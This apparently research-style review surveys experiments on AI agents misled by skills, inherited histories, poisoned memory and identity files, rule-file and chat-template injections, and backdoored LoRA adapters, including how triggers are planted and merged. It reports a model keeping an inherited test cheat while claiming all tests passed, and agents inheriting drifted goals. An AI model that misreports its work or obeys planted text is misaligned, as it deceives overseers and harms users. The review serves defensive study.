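For Qwen3-30B with skills, the guard cut the unsafe action rate from 86.7% to 44.0% on household tasks, from 30.7% to 6.9% on AgentHarm and from 66.2% to 20.0% on LPS-Bench. It also lowered accuracy on benign tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 points, but the agent was still slightly more accurate than an unguarded agent without skills. With the guard on, skills did not raise the unsafe action rate on AgentHarm, but they still raised it by 5.3 points on household tasks and 3.1 points on LPS-Bench.

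This is a good result for a check that needs no retraining and leaves the skills in place. But the check still lets through violations on 44% of harmful household requests, so it can't be the only safeguard.

### Do skills change ability or inclination?

Skills could have this effect by teaching the agent how to carry out harmful requests that it was already willing to attempt but kept failing at. They could instead change the agent's disposition, making it more willing to act on requests it would otherwise have declined.

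Refusal rates would help show whether the agent became more able or more willing to act, but Zhang and colleagues don't report them. They score an agent as safe whether it refuses to microwave the phone or tries but can't find the microwave. The controls don't separate the two explanations either, because a relevant procedure shows the agent how to do a job but may also make the job look routine. The paired runs rule out a difference in the requests, and the 24 incomplete runs show that the agent did more than before but didn't always gain enough skill to finish. The phone example suggests that the agent became more willing, since it had refused at first, but it is a single case.

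The individual results don't fit the idea that skills simply made the agents better at everything, even though accuracy and the unsafe action rate both rose by an average of 10.3 points. On LPS-Bench, skills raised Nemotron-30B's accuracy by 23.7 points and its unsafe action rate by only 1.2, while they raised Mistral-24B's accuracy by 1.5 points and its unsafe action rate by 16.4. Across all 15 combinations, the correlation between the two gains is about −0.6. If added ability explained both, the correlation should be positive. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the benchmarks differ in many ways and Nemotron's unsafe action rate on LPS-Bench was already high.

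*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence, including on larger models. In the study, agents stored lessons from benign tasks and retrieved them for later ones. The success rate of harmful requests rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 17% to 23% on 100 harmful browser tasks, and from 30.1% to 39.0% on household tasks. When the researchers replaced the lessons with equally long additions to the system instructions, the rates mostly stayed close to their starting levels.

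Three annotators then examined cases that had flipped from safe to unsafe and chose a main cause for each. In 18% to 39% of the household cases and up to 17% of the browser cases, depending on the model, the lesson had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which let the agent complete a task it had previously failed. These cases reflect a gain in ability. In the other cases, the lesson had supplied a procedure, which could have affected either ability or inclination.

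The best evidence that an agent's memory affects its willingness to act comes from a test in which agents also stored records of refusing harmful requests. These records largely prevented the rise in harmful behavior, but the agents also completed fewer benign tasks, apparently because they refused too often. A record of a refusal doesn't show an agent how to do anything, so it probably worked by making the agent less willing to act. If so, a memory full of completed tasks could plausibly make it more willing. The refusals may instead have displaced useful procedures, since the agent retrieved only three entries at a time.

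Both effects are probably real, but how much each contributes is unknown. Zhang and colleagues' paired requests would allow a cleaner test, using only the harmful requests whose benign twin the agent had completed without skills. Completing the twin would show that the agent could already do that kind of work. If many of those runs still turned unsafe when the agent had skills, ability would be a poor explanation.

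Under either explanation, the harmful act comes partly from a changed disposition. No text told the agent to do it, and the skills never mention harmful requests, yet they affect how the agent handles such requests. But random skills had almost no effect on average, so the change seems limited to work similar to what the skill describes.

The effect can carry over to later sessions if agents write their own skills. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents first completed unsafe tasks and saved what they had learned as skills. The researchers then cleared everything except the skills and gave the agents benign tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method produced unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over to the new session. This meets the test of persistence, although the harm began with an unsafe task. Checking skills both when the agent saved them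 and when it retrieved them cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

### Taking over from an agent that has strayed

Software may switch an agent to a different model halfway through a job, and the new model inherits the earlier messages and unfinished work. That history enters the context like any other text, though few operators would think of it as a component.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the earlier agent has abandoned its goal. It used a stock-trading simulation from *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). The agent manages a hedge fund's portfolio, and its system prompt tells it to maximize profits and ignore emissions. Each quarter, it receives a budget and a list of stocks with accurate growth forecasts. It also receives messages pressing it to do the opposite of its instructions, such as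 emails from stakeholders who object to the fund's environmental record.

Menon and colleagues measured goal drift at each step t by where the money was:

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money invested according to the goal − money invested against it) / total budget

Suppose the agent has 100 to invest and puts 30 into stocks that fit its goal and 70 into stocks that go against it. The difference is −40, so drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.7. Drift ranges from 0, when all the money is in stocks that fit the goal, to 1, when it is all in stocks that go against it. An agent that invests nothing scores 0.5, so a score near the middle can mean that money was left uninvested rather than split between the two kinds of stock. The formula uses only current holdings, so an agent that bought the wrong stocks can return to 0 by selling them and putting all its money into stocks that fit its goal.

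GPT-4o-mini drifted under pressure alone, but all the newer models stayed at or very near zero drift for 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the history of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the drift and generally increased it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered.

The table summarizes this test and two others. In the goal-reversal test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimizing emissions. The model kept its own history and got no notice of the change. In the conflict test, the system prompt set one goal and a user message immediately set the opposite one.

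| Model | After taking over a drifting run | After goal reversal | In a system–user conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered | Adopted new goal | Always followed system prompt |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovered | Adopted new goal | Always followed system prompt |
| Qwen3-235B | Increased the drift | Kept old goal | Third-best at following system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Increased the drift | Adopted new goal | Mostly followed user |
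| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Usually knew the goal, struggled to pursue it | Adopted new goal | Mostly followed user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Didn't reliably recover | Kept old goal | Mostly followed user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Usually knew the goal, struggled to pursue it | Adopted new goal | Did better than the standard version |

The conflict test, which measured how well a model obeyed its system prompt, was a poor predictor of which models would resist drift. Qwen3-235B came third at obeying the system prompt but was among the worst at resisting an inherited history. The Gemini models usually sided with the user in the conflict test, yet they switched goals promptly in the reversal test. Operators therefore can't replace a long simulation with a quick test of obedience.

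Arike and colleagues had found evidence that agents running on older models drift largely because they continue the pattern of earlier turns, and less because the goal is far back in the context. The agents drifted less when the researchers replaced the first phase of a run with one long message of repeated filler, and more when they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences.

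### Is it really a new goal?

Some of the drift looks like a change of goal. Qwen3-235B's system prompt told it to ignore emissions, but after taking over, it described an environmentally friendly holding as part of the fund's commitment to sustainability. Assuming that it now favored low emissions would have predicted its behavior better than assuming that it was pursuing its assigned goal.

Other cases look more like inertia. In a further test, the agent had to minimize emissions under its system prompt until the fund fell below a threshold, and then maximize profits. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and the next ten steps, and then a newer model took over. With a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the other models recognized the current goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited.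 Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to reallocate its whole portfolio, but an agent that puts all its new money toward the assigned goal hasn't really adopted a different one.

Unclear instructions also explain some of the drift. GPT-5-mini struggled to recover until the researchers added a line to the system prompt saying that the budget included existing investments. The line made little difference for most other models.

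The takeover test also has limits. Every model inherited the same GPT-4o-mini run, and the pressure continued after the takeover, so the test shows the combined effect of that history and the pressure. The simulation also sends messages praising an agent once it drifts, so a model that took over could have been responding to apparent approval from stakeholders as well as to the earlier agent's choices.

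A second simulation produced less inherited drift. The agent orders the queue in an emergency room, and its assigned goal is to put insured patients first, whatever their condition. An inversion is an uninsured patient placed ahead of an insured one, and drift is the share of possible inversions that occur. After taking over a drifting run under pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept a noticeable amount of drift. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, though they also suggest that the models' own values could matter. An agent in this simulation drifts by treating the sickest patients first, so the metric measures departure from the assigned goal, which isn't always harmful.

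Inherited histories don't fit neatly into the three grades. The history contains no instruction to change the new agent's goal, although the messages around the history encourage that change. In the clearest cases, such as Qwen3-235B's, the agent did change what it pursued, but this happened within the same task and session. Menon and colleagues didn't test whether the new preference would spread to unrelated work or persist in a new session.

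### Inherited misconduct in newer models

The models in these trading tests date from 2025 or earlier. A related test from November 2026, in Wu, Pappu and colleagues' *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, covers much newer models, although it concerns inherited cheating rather than an abandoned goal. The models took over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on a coding test, endorsed misconduct or written a false record. To pass, the new model had to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims about it.

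Five frontier models passed 81% of these takeovers on average, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. The scores varied widely:

- Gemini 4 Argon: 98%
- GPT-6.1 Sol: 89%
- GPT-6 Astra: 84%
- Claude Fable 5.1: 70%
- Claude Opus 5.5: 64%

Wu and colleagues scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain most of the failures. In coding tasks, the frontier models failed 56 of 165 takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. Often the model had pointed out the problem but left it in. In one case, Opus 5.5 took over code containing a line that returned a wrong answer to satisfy a faulty test. It called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all the tests passed.

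Leaving someone else's cheat in place is weaker evidence of a changed goal than Qwen3-235B's trading, because the model didn't decide to cheat itself. But it shows that inherited work remains a problem for some of the strongest models. Showing the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed reduced the number of runs in which edited test files remained from 17 of 18 to 1. It helped much less with code written to satisfy a faulty test, which remained in 16 of 24 runs instead of 22.

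In any takeover test, the model may realize it didn't write the earlier turns. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of planted histories of misconduct when asked who had written them. Models asked only to continue a conversation almost never raised the issue, but they sometimes went back to their usual behavior without comment. A test with a borrowed history may therefore understate how strongly an agent would follow its own history.

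Operators can also pass on less of the history. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports that stronger coding agents did better work when they received less of a weaker model's record. A shorter history may also reduce inherited drift. In the goal-switching version of the trading simulation, Menon and colleagues found that most models drifted less when the first phase of the inherited history was 16 steps long rather than 32. The two lengths came from separate runs, though, so this didn't test cutting down a long record. A shorter record also wouldn't remove a cheat already in the code.

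## Experiments with identity files, memory and retrieved prompts

Memory and identity files are probably the most important text components an agent loads. Each history that an agent inherited in the handoff tests affected one job, but a sentence in a file that reloads at every startup can affect every later job, including work its writer never had in mind. Agents also edit many of these files themselves, so an outsider can change one without access to the owner's computer by getting the agent to make a note.

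Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compare these files to a computer's storage in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. They point out that assistants like OpenClaw reload the files at every startup and treat them as authoritative, without checking for tampering.

A line in memory can lead an agent to do things the user didn't ask for, as a harmless example shows. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) added to an agent's memory the writing convention that suitable reports should include a short review of risks and assumptions. They gave the agent, running on GPT-5.5, 30 office tasks that didn't call for such a review. The agent included a review in 14 tasks with the convention and in none without it. The effect disappeared when the user's request overrode the convention, and the number of tasks with a review fell to 4 when a second line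 in memory discouraged unrequested additions.

The convention covers reports in general, so the agent's behavior is closer to following a very broad instruction than to a change in disposition. But the owner can override a remembered line only by anticipating its effect.

### Two sessions on a live assistant

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested what happens when the remembered text is hostile. They sort an agent's persistent files into three groups by function:

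- Capability covers what the agent can do, meaning its skills and their scripts.
- Identity covers the agent's character, its rules and its owner's profile (SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, AGENTS.md and USER.md).
- Knowledge covers what the agent has learned (MEMORY.md).

The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to their own live Gmail and Stripe accounts, with Stripe in test mode so that no money moved. The test covered 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing the owner's passport scan to a stranger or refunding all recent payments. They tested each of four models on 12 cases without poisoning and 76 with it, and averaged the results over five runs.

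Each attack had two phases. In the first, a message got the agent to change one of its files, or the researchers installed a poisoned skill. In the second, usually in a new session, an ordinary-sounding request gave the agent a chance to do harm. For example, the researchers planted a false record that the owner regularly issued refunds in batches. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, the agent issued them without checking, although it had asked for confirmation when the record was absent.

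Identity attacks worked slightly differently. In one, the planted text listed an attacker's address as the owner's backup location. The agent still treated its credentials as sensitive but uploaded them because it considered the destination authorized.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The table shows how often that happened.

| Poisoned files | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
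|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |

These totals combine two failures, accepting the planted text and later acting on it. To separate them, Wang and colleagues also ran the second phase with the poisoned text already in the files. The next table gives the results for long-term memory, identity files and the two kinds of poisoned skill. Skills have no acceptance rate because installing a skill puts its contents in place automatically.

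| Model | Memory: accepted | Memory: later harm | Identity: accepted | Identity: later harm | Skill text: harm | Skill script: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98.3% | 89.2% | 93.1% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.3% | 100% | 85.4% | 91.5% | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 85.0% | 96.2% | 76.2% | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 80.0% | 65.4% | 60.8% | 3.3% | 100% |

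Capability attacks had a 55.4% success rate against Opus 4.6, almost entirely because of scripts, which it ran every time. It followed hostile text in a skill only 3.3% of the time. The script attacks are a form of code compromise, and better judgment about instructions wouldn't prevent them unless the model also read the scripts before running them. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the scripts and refused to run them.

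Opus 4.6 resisted text in skills but acted on 80% of the false claims planted in its memory file. It acted on only 40% of similar claims planted earlier in a single conversation. A plausible reason is that a claim in the memory file looks like something the agent has already established.

The acceptance rates are less alarming than they look, because an assistant has to write down what its owner dictates to be of much use, and the test software sent its messages over Telegram, the channel the owner would use. An attacker would need to be able to speak as the owner or trick the owner into pasting a prompt.

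The memory and identity attacks change the agent's disposition, but only narrowly: the agent treats one kind of action as routine or one address as trusted. Every second-phase request was written to fit the planted text, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent also became more careless with unrelated work.

### Defenses made of more text

Wang and colleagues tried three defenses on Sonnet 4.5, each of which added safety text to a different kind of file. The most effective was a skill containing a checklist for the agent to work through before any consequential action. It cut the success rate of knowledge attacks from 89.2% to 17.5% and that of identity attacks from 85.4% to 9.2%. Capability attacks still succeeded 63.8% of the time, since a script can cause harm without the agent consulting the checklist.

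The checklist also had to be loaded explicitly at the start of each session. When the researchers only installed the skill, the agent didn't open it on its own, even before sensitive operations. Knowledge and identity attacks then still succeeded 71.7% and 76.2% of the time. With safety principles in AGENTS.md, where an owner might naturally put them, the rates were still 55.0% and 49.2%.

The researchers also tried protecting the files with a rule that the agent must show its owner any change that could affect future sessions and wait for approval before writing it. The success rate of hostile writes to memory and identity files fell from 87.0% to 5.0% on average, but that of legitimate writes fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. Sonnet 4.5 accepted a slightly larger share of the hostile writes (16.8%) than of the legitimate ones (13.2%), so the rule made it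 more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

In practice, the rule may block fewer legitimate updates than it did in these results, because it tells the agent to ask, and an update still waiting for approval would have counted as blocked. However, owners would have to answer a lot of questions, and some would presumably start approving changes without reading them.

Hardening the whole platform also has uneven effects. Niu and colleagues found that a security-focused version of OpenClaw cut the success rate of their attacks on GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly by removing vulnerable features. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, the same version made attacks on persistent files more successful.

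### Remembering a claim without acting on it

Ma and colleagues started from a weaker attacker, who can't message the agent and can only place text where it will read it during legitimate work, such as in an email, a chat post, a forum or a marketplace listing. This turned out to be enough. With no defense, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually copied the attacker's claim into its memory. In a new session, it then did the following:

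- sent a hidden copy of an email to an extra address in 21 of 30 trials
- repeated a chat message in an extra channel in 28 of 30
- took technical information from the attacker's source in 30 of 30
- relied on the attacker's marketplace listing in 18 of 30

In the first two cases the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to look for a problem. Across four models, the attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials.

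Their defense, ZoneClaw, lets the agent save such claims but restricts what can guide its actions. It divides memory into a policy file that no agent can edit, a trusted zone and an untrusted zone. One process reads outside content and records claims, with their sources, in the untrusted zone. A second process, the gatekeeper, checks each claim against the policy and trusted memory, and moves it into the trusted zone only if it passes. The processes that plan and carry out tasks never see the untrusted zone.

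This reduced successful attacks to 6 of 480, and the agents still completed the user's task in 458 trials. On Sonnet 4.6, the attacker's claim remained in untrusted memory in 119 of 120 trials but never reached the trusted zone. In a separate test, the gatekeeper promoted three harmless facts in all 30 trials, so it wasn't just refusing everything.

The cross-check seems to matter as much as the zones. When the researchers removed it, the gatekeeper promoted hostile claims in 46 of 60 trials, although only 5 led to harm. They also tested 30 attacks by attackers who knew the design and either planted fake evidence of approval or split a claim into harmless-looking pieces. None of these attacks succeeded.

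These results are much better than those from file protection, and I think controlling the use of memories is more promising than controlling writes to memory. However, the same team designed the attacks and the defense, and it tested attackers who knew the design against only one model in one scenario. A legitimate email about a new procedure might also stay in the untrusted zone if nothing in trusted memory supports it. The defense also depends on a trustworthy user and a clean starting workspace, so it doesn't address poisoned files that the user installs or public skills that rewrite an agent's stated purpose.

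### Preferences that affect unrelated answers

The attacks above plant a fact or rule that applies to a later request. A vague preference can affect a wider range of requests. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had five models summarize a news article containing one visible line addressed to AI assistants, then write notes about the user. In a later session, with those notes in memory, the models answered questions about everyday decisions in health, money, law and safety.

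Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the line to memory every time, as if the user had asked for very short answers without warnings. Afterwards, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's left out at least one critical item, compared with 21% and 7% after the same article without the line. In one case, memory also recorded that the user had an attached garage, and the user asked where to put a generator out of the rain. Gemini's usual 333-word answer opened with a warning against running the generator indoors or in the garage. With the planted preference, Gemini answered in five words and gave no warning.

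The planted line had no measurable effect on answers from GPT-6 Luna, which rarely saved a preference for brevity, or Claude Haiku 5.5, which never saved one. GLM-5.3 Flash fell in between, with omissions rising from 11% to 34%.

Twenty of the questions were about choices that depend on the user's own values, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. The models almost never chose for the user when the memory was neutral. When it contained the planted preference, DeepSeek named an option without explaining the trade-off in 95% of answers, and Gemini did so in 80%.

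This is the best evidence among these text experiments for a changed disposition. The shift appeared in new sessions and on topics unrelated to the article, and it included making decisions for the user, which wasn't part of the planted preference. Much of the shift may come from the models following the preference literally, since a very short answer with no caveats leaves little room for a trade-off, but the result for the user is the same.

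Even without an attacker, when the user had really asked for short, simple answers, omissions rose for all five models, from 4% to 14% for Haiku 5.5 and from 4% to 12% for Luna. A system instruction never to leave out important information mostly made the models admit that something was missing. Having the models list the essential points before seeing the user's profile worked better, restoring more of the content in four of the five models.

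*Remembered as Brief* tests one later question at a time. *MemoryDojo* (2026) uses longer sequences of up to 60 task sessions, which span four domains and share one memory. This design can show whether poison from one kind of work affects another, which is needed to tell a broad change from a narrow one.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

Businesses have already tried to plant preferences in AI assistants' memories for promotional purposes. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that were designed to do this. The prompts were usually behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing instructions to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source.

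The companies were real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free tools generate the buttons. The prompt arrives as the user's own message, so a defense that treats only web pages and tool results as untrusted would miss it.

How often this works is unknown. Microsoft gives no success rate, but reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier attacks no longer work on its own Copilot. The closest measurement is probably the source-redirection test by Ma and colleagues, in which an undefended agent used the planted source every time. But that agent routinely writes operating notes for itself, and a consumer assistant may save less. The experiments on advertising in tool descriptions did not establish whether a preference could outlast the advertisement. A preference saved in memory could, but nobody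 appears to have measured how these commercial prompts affect later recommendations.

### Prompts from libraries, servers and document stores

Agents also load prompts that other people wrote for reuse. The evidence on these is patchy.

| Component | Who can write it | When it loads | Measured effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt | Anyone who publishes one | When a user copies it in | Apparently none |
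| MCP prompt template | The server's author | When the agent's software requests it | Not tested across frameworks |
| Retrieved document | Anyone who can get text into the store | When it matches a query | Mostly separate attack studies |
| Project rule file | The project's contributors, or whoever shared the file | At the start of a session | Tests on coding agents |
| Chat template | The model's maker or anyone who redistributes it | At every call to the model | Tests on 18 models |

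Shared prompt libraries are the largest gap in the evidence. Microsoft warns that a copied prompt can contain commands that alter an assistant's memory, but there seems to be no estimate of how many do or how well they work. Shaikh and Montaruli listed poisoned prompt templates from MCP servers as an attack type in their November 2026 study, but couldn't test them because none of the frameworks they studied exposed a way to load one. That protects those frameworks for now, but it means the study doesn't show how a model would respond to a poisoned template.

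Document stores have received more attention. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes planting rules in long-term memory, hiding backdoors in the database that an agent searches, and poisoning the source documents. Two attacks from 2024, PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison, target such stores, but their results may not carry over to current models. A poisoned document enters the context only when a query retrieves it, so it should affect fewer tasks than a line in a startup file. But it is harder for an owner to find among thousands of other documents. The study of stored lessons described earlier suggests that even harmless retrieved text can increase harmful behavior.

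### Project rule files

Rule files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md contain a project's instructions for coding agents. Writing a good one takes effort, so developers often download shared files. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues added text to such files that directed the agent to replace a common Python package with an attacker's version. They refined the text automatically on one agent, then tried it on others, with manual confirmation switched off.

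Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, imported the attacker's package in 31% to 59% of tasks, depending on which package the attack targeted. Cursor did so in 69% to 98% of tasks, and GPT-5.5, in an open-source framework, did so in 39% to 98%. Attacks using poisoned tool descriptions succeeded against GPT-5.5 much less often, at a rate of 12.4%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the attacks were different and the researchers had optimized the wording of the package attack.

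Most of these tasks involved writing a single file from scratch. On 43 tasks that required changes across an existing repository, the success rate was only 18.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra code in the context, which makes the planted text a smaller part of what the model reads. Real projects look more like these 43 tasks, so the main reported rates probably overstate the risk in everyday use.

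The researchers also examined 87 Claude Code runs. In 22, the agent restated the planted rule and complied. In 33, it tried the attacker's package but returned to the genuine one when the import failed. In 3, it recognized the text as an attack but complied anyway, as Claude Sonnet 5 had occasionally done with tool descriptions. These are instructed acts because the rule names the package to replace, even though the file loads in every session.

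Rules files can also do damage without any hostile text. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a preregistered test of one rules file on four commercial coding agents. One agent lost a third of its score on hidden tests, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program that comes with a downloadable model. It arranges a conversation into the text the model reads and adds the role tags. Many people download compressed copies of models from third parties, and anyone who redistributes a copy can edit its template.

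In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed models' chat templates but not their weights. When a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, the template inserted a hidden instruction before the operator's system prompt. Across 18 models, an instruction to give wrong answers cut average accuracy on factual questions from about 90% to 15%, but accuracy barely changed when the phrase was absent.

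They then tested three models as agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. The attacker succeeded in 68.9% of runs with the trigger phrase for GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% for Mistral-8B and 19.2% for Qwen3-8B, but in less than 1% of runs without it. Qwen3-8B often ran out of room while reasoning or considered only the user's task, so its lower rate doesn't seem to reflect better judgment.

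The template is code, but the harm depends on the model following the inserted text, so this is an instructed act. From the outside it looks like a hidden behavior trained into the weights, but a tester can tell the difference by running the same weights with the original template.

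## Experiments with adapters that misbehave on a trigger

The chat-template attacks hid an instruction in text, where a careful tester could find it. An adapter can also behave well until a trigger appears, but its file contains only numbers, so a tester has no instruction to read.

In the usual threat model, the adapter's publisher chooses the training data, trains the adapter, tests it and writes the description on the download page. The user has the adapter but not its training data, and doesn't know the trigger. Lelle also assumes that the publisher can't alter the base model or insert text into the user's prompts. The limit on inserting text matters less for an agent that reads emails and web pages written by strangers, because anyone who knows the trigger may be able to send it. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) expect users to set off the backdoor themselves, since the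 trigger can be as common as a politician's name.

To make a backdoored adapter, the publisher adds a few poisoned examples to an ordinary training set. These examples contain the trigger and show the unwanted behavior. Training reduces the adapter's errors on all the examples together. Because the poisoned inputs look like ordinary ones apart from the trigger, the easiest way to fit both kinds is to misbehave only when the trigger appears. Ordinary test questions don't contain the trigger, so accuracy on them hardly changes.

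### Twenty-five examples in a small classifier

Lelle measured how many poisoned examples it takes to plant a backdoor in an adapter. The adapter was trained on Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to label prompts as injection attacks or benign. The training data combined 546 ordinary examples with injection attacks that began with a trigger phrase and were labeled "benign". The backdoor succeeded if putting the trigger before a real attack caused the finished classifier to label it benign.

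With 10 poisoned examples, the trigger got 1 of 60 test attacks through, the same as with no poisoning, but with 25 it got all 60 through. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as the clean adapter's, so a standard accuracy report would have shown nothing wrong.

Lelle repeated the experiment on a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often the trigger worked. Some figures are averages over three or four adapters, and others come from a single adapter.

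| Poisoned examples | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples, so its size did not protect it. Near the threshold, results varied widely by chance. With five poisoned examples, the three 7-billion-parameter adapters had success rates of 3%, 15% and 58%, although they differed only in which attacks Lelle had poisoned and in other random choices during training.

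The backdoor also worked more often at higher ranks. With 25 poisoned examples in the smaller model, the trigger worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. Ordinary accuracy was about the same at all three ranks. A rank-8 adapter evidently has enough capacity for the classification task but too little to fit the backdoor reliably as well.

### What the model learned to recognize

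The trigger phrase cited a section of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Lelle tried 42 opening phrases to find out what the smaller Qwen model was responding to. After training with 50 poisoned examples, the model misbehaved 96% of the time when the phrase cited a different RFC and 90% of the time when it cited an RFC with no section number, but only 17% of the time when it cited another technical standard in the same format. The model had learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to the exact phrase or to technical citations in general.

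Llama 3.2 1B learned something different from the same data. In the two adapters where training successfully installed the backdoor, almost any opening phrase that began with a lowercase "per", the first word of the trigger, activated it. Even a meaningless phrase starting with "perfunctory" worked at least 85% of the time. In a third adapter, the original trigger worked only about 30% of the time. When Lelle gave Qwen a longer trigger made of common words, the trigger worked 79% of the time on average, and no other kind of phrase activated the backdoor.

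A publisher therefore has limited control over what sets off a backdoor, and ordinary users may set it off by accident. A tester can't count on finding the backdoor by trying phrases that resemble the trigger, because the model may have learned to respond to a different kind of resemblance.

These results are weak evidence of how agents would behave. The classifier answers with one word, and the backdoor only has to change that word. An agent would have to notice the trigger somewhere in a long context and then carry out a harmful action with correctly formed tool calls, perhaps over several steps. The training set was also small, so 25 examples made up about 4% of it, and Lelle didn't test whether 25 would be enough among 50,000.

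The experiment is more relevant to the defenses around an agent. Some operators use small classifiers to screen the text an agent reads, and a backdoored classifier would let through any attack that contained the trigger.

### Adding a backdoor to someone else's adapter

People download adapters because they are useful, so a malicious publisher needs useful adapters to hide backdoors in. Training a new one for every task would be slow. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* by training an adapter only on the backdoor and then adding it to a finished math adapter for Llama-2-7B, with no further training. The merged model mentioned Amazon in 90% of its answers to questions about OpenAI, up from none. Its math score fell only from 30.2% to 29.9%.

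In this first version, Liu and colleagues added the thin matrices of the two adapters before multiplying them. If B₁ and A₁ belong to the task adapter and B₂ and A₂ to the backdoor adapter, the change to a weight matrix is (leaving out the scale factors):

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ are the changes the two adapters learned. B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ are untrained by-products that can interfere with both the task and the backdoor.

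One way to avoid the by-products is to have the two adapters change different matrices. A language model contains attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. If the task adapter changes only attention matrices and the backdoor adapter changes only feed-forward ones, no matrix receives changes from both. The adapters can still affect each other, because each layer works on the output of the one before it.

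Backdoors also seem to sit mainly in the feed-forward layers. In 2024, Liu and colleagues removed the feed-forward part of a backdoored math adapter, and mentions of Amazon fell from 92.5% to 35% with no loss in math performance. Lelle found a similar pattern by replacing some of a backdoored classifier's activations with those of a clean one. Replacing the output of one feed-forward component across four layers cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%, while doing the same to an attention component never brought it below 47%. Lelle compared only one pair of adapters, but the two studies agree even though they used different models and tasks.

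By 2025, Liu and colleagues had based the attack on the feed-forward-only adapter. On Llama 3.1 8B, the merged adapters showed the backdoor behavior in 95.8% of triggered tests. They averaged 84.8% on commonsense questions, compared with 87.5% for the task adapters alone. Coding scores fell more, from 43.7% to 34.9% on Llama and from 34.3% to 19.7% on Mistral 7B. Many users would notice that loss if they had the original adapter for comparison.

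Most shared LoRA adapters used to change only attention matrices. In May 2025, 71% of those shared for Llama-2-7B changed only two kinds of attention matrix. For Llama 3.1 8B, 70% also changed the feed-forward matrices, so a backdoor in those matrices would overlap with the adapter's own changes. Merging such an adapter with a backdoor adapter that changed only the feed-forward matrices still worked, with a 95% success rate. The rate was only 61.5% when the backdoor adapter changed every matrix.

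### A retest on newer models

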